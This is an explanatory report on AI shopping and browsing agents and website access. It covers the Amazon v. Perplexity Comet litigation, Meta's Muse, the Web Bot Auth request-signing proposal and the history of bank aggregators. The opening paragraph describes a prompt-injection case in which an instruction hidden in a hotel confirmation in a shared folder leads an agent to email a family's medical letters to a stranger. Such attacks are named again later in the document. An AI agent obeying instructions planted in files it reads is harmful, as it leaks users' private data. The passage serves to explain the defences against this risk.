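Files shared with the agent's account also tend to accumulate, as logins do in Brave's isolated profile. If the agent still has access to a travel folder from June when the user shares the family's medical letters in September, an instruction hidden in a hotel confirmation in that folder could get it to email the letters to a stranger. Removing the agent's access to shared files when each task ends would prevent this, as would using a separate account for each kind of task.

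## Amazon, the banks and whether websites accept agents

Limited credentials, such as a separate account and a prepaid card, don't help an agent at a website that refuses agents, as Amazon does. Amazon has been in court with Perplexity over the Comet browser since November 2025. In August 2026 the case led to the first federal appeals court ruling on whether agents may lawfully enter a website for their users, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

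### Amazon's complaint

Before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and it repeated this after the launch. Much of the dispute concerns the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to each site to give its name and version. Comet's string didn't reveal when the agent was active. The appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), notes that a string that did so would have allowed Amazon to block the agent. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

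Amazon suspended the accounts of some customers who used agents, then reversed course, according to the privacy association IAPP. Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking* reports that the complaint accused Perplexity's Comet browser of posing as Google Chrome and bypassing Amazon's technical defences.

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Under the federal law it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year. Amazon said it had passed that sum just by paying staff to detect and block Comet.

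### Whose permission counts

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's, and she thought Amazon's permission was the one that mattered. The law firm Cooley's note *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that an agent may break the law on a site that prohibits agents, even with the user's approval.

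Chesney also refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond against Perplexity's possible losses, according to PPC Land. The appeals court suspended the order on 16 March, a day before it was due to take effect, as Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports, and later extended the suspension until it had decided the appeal.

Perplexity argued on appeal that it had never entered Amazon's computers. When a user gives Comet's agent a shopping task, the browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's pages. The agent sends screenshots of them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on what to do next. Perplexity compared this to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, which people would not describe as Apple visiting Amazon.

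Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide anything, whereas Perplexity's servers direct each step of the agent's work. At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested another analogy, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in. He added that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy", according to Stockopedia.

The three judges sided with Perplexity on 4 August. Their reasoning went like this:

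1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The agent is a tool, so the question is whether Perplexity used it to get in.
2. Access, as the Supreme Court defined it in an earlier case, means entering a computer system or a part of one.
3. Only the user's browser exchanges data with Amazon's servers. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions doesn't amount to entering them.
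4. The user therefore accessed Amazon, with the agent's help.
5. If the law is ambiguous, the court has to read it in the defendant's favour, because it is mainly a criminal statute. Amazon's reading could even have made its own customers accomplices to a crime.

For the third step, the court quoted a description of Comet from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla had joined. The American Civil Liberties Union also filed a brief supporting Perplexity.

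The hardest precedent for Perplexity was a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable under the hacking law. Power had its users' permission to send messages through Facebook and continued after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguishes that case because the judges assumed Power had accessed Facebook and considered only whether it was authorised. That is a fair reading, but the difference is slight. A judge who thought Perplexity had entered Amazon's servers could still follow the Power ruling and find that the customer's permission wasn't enough. The August opinion doesn't settle that question because it doesn't rule on authorisation.

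The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Amazon's security expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks that researchers had described, and the only shopping site in his examples wasn't Amazon. Brave's and Zenity's attacks show that Comet put its users in danger, but they targeted mailboxes and a password vault, so they were weak evidence of damage to a shop.

Kieran McCarthy, a lawyer who had called Chesney's decision "shockingly poor", notes in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that the appeals court appears to have agreed with him. But the opinion is narrow. It applies to the facts then before the court and leaves open other kinds of claim against Perplexity. The judges add in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

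### From hacking to contract

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that site owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, according to MLex (2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. It also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

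Contract law is awkward for Amazon because, as IAPP points out, Amazon's rules on agents address the customers who use them, so it is usually the customer who breaks the rules, not the agent's maker. Amazon can close a customer's account, but it has already tried suspensions and backed down, and suing customers for using agents would be worse.

The latest ruling, reported on 1 December 2026, removed some of Amazon's amended claims but let those about Comet on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge had also suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable. The August reasoning might not apply to either kind of claim. If a Perplexity employee was operating the browser, the user and the company may be the same party. If the iPhone version loads Amazon's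 pages on Perplexity's servers, the customer's device is no longer between the two companies. The ruling lets Amazon try to prove its remaining claims but doesn't find that Perplexity broke the law.

### Muse, which runs somewhere else

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop and book appointments, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from the agent, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse and showing its users a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the store's conditions of use.

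Bishop (2026) first reported the dispute in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Amazon complained that Meta hadn't asked permission, that Muse doesn't identify itself and that it seems to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can use a stored password without seeing it. That addresses the concern about the model seeing passwords, but Amazon can't verify the claim, and Meta still holds the password.

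Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse runs in a secure virtual machine, asks for confirmation before sensitive actions and has a second agent check whatever it sends online. If Meta hosts that machine, Meta's computers fetch Amazon's pages, and the argument that worked for Perplexity in August would be much weaker for Meta.

An agent in the user's own browser, with all of the user's cookies, can do the most damage if something goes wrong, but it also has the best legal defence because the user is clearly the one visiting the site. An agent that starts signed out on a provider's computer protects its user better, but its maker is easier to identify, block and sue.

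Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. The comparison is partly right, since Meta would stand between many shoppers and one shop. But a delivery app lists the restaurant's menu under its own brand, while Muse logs in to an account the customer already has, and in that respect is more like an assistant sent to do someone's shopping.

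Amazon also has commercial reasons to block agents. It sells advertising, and Perplexity has said that Amazon objects to agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for the adverts. The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026) reports Bloomberg's assessment that blocking agents does Amazon little harm while people mostly use them to research products. If people start to let agents buy, the agents may go to other shops. Amazon's chief executive said in April that it was talking to agent makers about an arrangement that would suit everyone. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, thinks it is still unclear how money would change hands and whether shoppers want agents at all.

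Amazon builds shopping agents itself. It says its tool for buying from other companies' sites identifies itself and lets brands opt out, and it is asking Meta and Perplexity for roughly the same. But brands have to object to keep Amazon's tool away, whereas Amazon wants other companies' agents to stay off its site unless it has agreed.

### How an agent can prove what it is

A user-agent string proves nothing, because any program can send any text. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for a better label, which engineers have been developing at the IETF since 2025. It uses an existing standard for signing web requests and works like this:

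1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the site it is contacting, the address of the published key and an expiry time.
3. It sends the signature with the request.
4. The site fetches the public key, checks the signature and applies whatever rule it has for that company.

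The extra lines in a request look roughly like this:

```
Signature-Agent: "https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1775238720;expires=1775238780;
    keyid="(fingerprint of the key)";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:(the signature):
```

"@authority" stands for the site's host name. A shop that received this request couldn't reuse the signature at a bank, because the bank's host name is different. A stranger who copied the signature would have a minute to use it at the same shop.

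Cloudflare, which helped to write the proposal, checks these signatures for the websites it protects. Akamai, which also protects websites, supports them, and OpenAI signed the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025. Visa has based a scheme for shopping agents on the same method. The AgentCore Browser from Amazon's cloud business can sign its requests this way too, although Amazon's shop keeps agents out.

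A signature identifies the company behind the agent, but not the user or the task, and it doesn't limit what the agent may do. An agent that signs its requests and also sends the user's session cookie has the same authority as one that sends the cookie without signing. But the site can treat the signed agent differently, for example by refusing to let it add a new payee.

The method suits agents in remote browsers best. Perplexity couldn't put one secret key into every copy of Comet, since anyone who installed the browser could extract the key and sign as Perplexity. It would have to sign each request on its own servers or issue a separate key to each installation.

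### Why declare at all?

An agent's maker gains from a signature only if sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones. Let V be what a completed errand is worth to the maker, *a* the chance that a site serves an agent that declares itself, *q* the chance that an undeclared agent goes unnoticed, and L the cost of being caught. Declaring pays when:

```
a × V  >  q × V − (1 − q) × L
```

In the FP-Agent study, Cloudflare's bot detection caught one agent in seven. This is a count of products on one test site, not a probability for any real shop, but it can serve as an illustration, with *q* at 6/7. If nothing happens to agents that sites catch, *L* is zero, and a maker should declare its agent only if more than 86% of sites would serve it. At a site like Amazon, which turns away all outside agents, *a* is zero, and declaring makes sense only if the loss from being caught is more than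 six times the value of the errand.

The August ruling lowered *L* for agents in the user's own browser, because it removed the threat of the hacking law for now. Amazon's contract claims may raise *L* again. Better detection would reduce *q*.

Raising *a* is the only change that gives makers something in return. A site could accept signed agents for some actions and list those actions in a permission manifest. A small hotel that wants bookings has good reason to do this, but a shop that earns money from what customers see before checkout has less.

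### When budgeting apps had the password

Banks had a similar dispute over apps that show customers all their accounts in one place. Yodlee began collecting account data in 1999, and the budgeting app Mint reached a wide audience in 2007. Customers typed their bank username and password into the app. The company behind it, called an aggregator, stored these details, logged in to the bank's website as the customer and copied balances and payments from the pages. This is known as screen scraping.

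With a customer's password, an app that needed only to read balances could also move money, a problem OAuth was meant to solve. American banks objected, and in late 2015 several of the largest slowed or blocked the aggregators' traffic. They could identify it fairly easily because huge numbers of logins came from a few companies' servers. Logins from an agent on the customer's own computer don't show this pattern. In 2019 the bank PNC made a security change that cut off many customers' payment apps, and suggested that they use Zelle, a payment service that PNC and other banks own. Aggregators kept logging in wherever they could because their customers wanted the service.

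### Europe and Britain

The European Union's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015 and applied from January 2018, gave the apps a conditional right to access customers' bank accounts. Detailed technical rules followed in September 2019. An app needs a licence from a financial regulator and must identify itself to the bank every time it connects. If the customer agrees, the bank must let the app in without first requiring a contract, and may refuse only for good reasons such as suspected fraud, so basic access is free in practice.

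Some banks co-operated reluctantly, building interfaces that worked badly or put customers through needless steps. In 2020 the European Banking Authority set out which obstacles were unlawful. Under the rules, a bank whose interface fails must let apps in through its customers' own login pages, unless its regulator has exempted it. The apps must still identify themselves.

The EU rules require something close to a payment capability. When a customer approves an online payment, the approval code must be specific to the payee and the amount, so changing either makes the code invalid.

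In 2016 the German competition authority found that banks had broken competition law with standard terms that forbade customers to enter their login details with competing payment services such as Sofort. Amazon's conditions of use restrict outside agents in much the same way, though one shop's terms are a different matter from a rule agreed on by a whole banking industry.

After an inquiry in 2016, Britain's competition authority went further on the technical side by ordering the nine largest banks to build a common interface, which opened in January 2018. Customers approve an app's access at their own bank, as in OAuth, with separate permissions for balances and transactions. More than 10 million people and businesses were using the system by July 2024, and about 15 million a year later.

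British banks also support variable recurring payments, which come closest to what paying the electricity bill requires. The customer approves a payee, a maximum for each payment, a maximum for each month and an end date. A licensed payment company can then send payments within those limits without asking the customer again. Since 2022 the largest banks have had to offer this for transfers between a customer's own accounts. Payments to other companies depend on agreements between banks and payment companies. If an agreement covers the electricity company, an agent could ask the payment company to pay the March bill without using the bank's website.

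### The United States

American banks moved away from password sharing mostly by private agreement. JPMorgan Chase and Intuit, which then owned Mint, agreed in 2017 to replace stored passwords with tokens that customers could cancel. In 2018 banks and financial technology companies founded the Financial Data Exchange, which maintains a common interface based on OAuth. By March 2025 it counted 114 million customer accounts connected through that interface.

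A 2010 law provided for customers' access to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue a rule to carry it out until October 2024. The rule would have required banks to build interfaces for authorised apps and barred them from charging for the data. A bank and two banking associations sued at once.

In 2025, after a change of government, the bureau asked the court to strike down its own rule, then said it would rewrite it instead. The 2024 rule remained in place, but that October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing it against the banks until the rewrite was finished.

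Fees had become the main dispute by then. JPMorgan told aggregators in July 2025 that it would start charging them for access. It complained of enormous numbers of requests, most of them made when the customer wasn't using the app. The aggregators answered that the data belonged to the customers and that the charges would ruin small apps. Plaid, the best-known aggregator, agreed to pay in September, and by November JPMorgan had agreements covering more than 95% of the requests it received.

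The rewrite may also affect AI agents. The 2010 law defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for a person. Congress had people and companies in mind. In August 2025, the bureau asked the public who should count as a representative. A company that runs an AI agent might claim to be a representative, but a narrow definition from the bureau would exclude it.

### What moved the banks, and what agents have

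| | Banks and budgeting apps | Shops and AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A right of entry | By law in the EU and Britain, by contract in the US | None, although the August ruling removes one ground for suing some agents' makers |
| A duty to identify oneself | In the EU and Britain, with a licence and a certificate | None in general; Web Bot Auth is voluntary |
| Common permissions | Balances, transactions, single payments, capped recurring payments | Drafts, and each site's own interface |
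| Rules on who pays for a mistake | A European bank refunds an unauthorised payment and can recover the money from a payment firm at fault | Mostly each company's terms |

The European combination worked because each side got something. Apps stopped using customers' passwords and identified themselves to the banks, and in exchange the banks could no longer turn them away. Web Bot Auth lets agents identify themselves to websites but doesn't oblige websites to accept them, so an agent that uses it only becomes easier to block.

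A general legal right for agents to access websites would be harder to justify than the one budgeting apps have to access bank accounts. Banks are few, regulators already supervise them, and a balance means the same thing at each. Shops vary much more, and requiring every small retailer to serve every agent would be a heavy burden. A rule for the largest platforms, similar to the British order to nine banks, seems more workable.

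The banks' experience also suggests that agents could first gain access through licensed companies that already connect to bank accounts. Such a company could offer its customers an agent, and the bank would see a familiar party with a scoped token. The agent would be subject to the limits the interface already enforces.

That plan is weakest when something goes wrong. Under American rules on electronic payments, a bank must reimburse customers for most unauthorised transfers. The protection doesn't cover transfers made by a person the customer gave access to, unless the customer has told the bank to stop accepting them. The appeals court called Comet's agent a tool, not a person, but it was interpreting a different law. If a hijacked agent pays a stranger from its owner's account, the owner could argue that nobody authorised the payment, and the bank could argue that the owner gave the agent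 the login. Until a court or regulator settles this, a cautious bank has good reason to block any agent it recognises.
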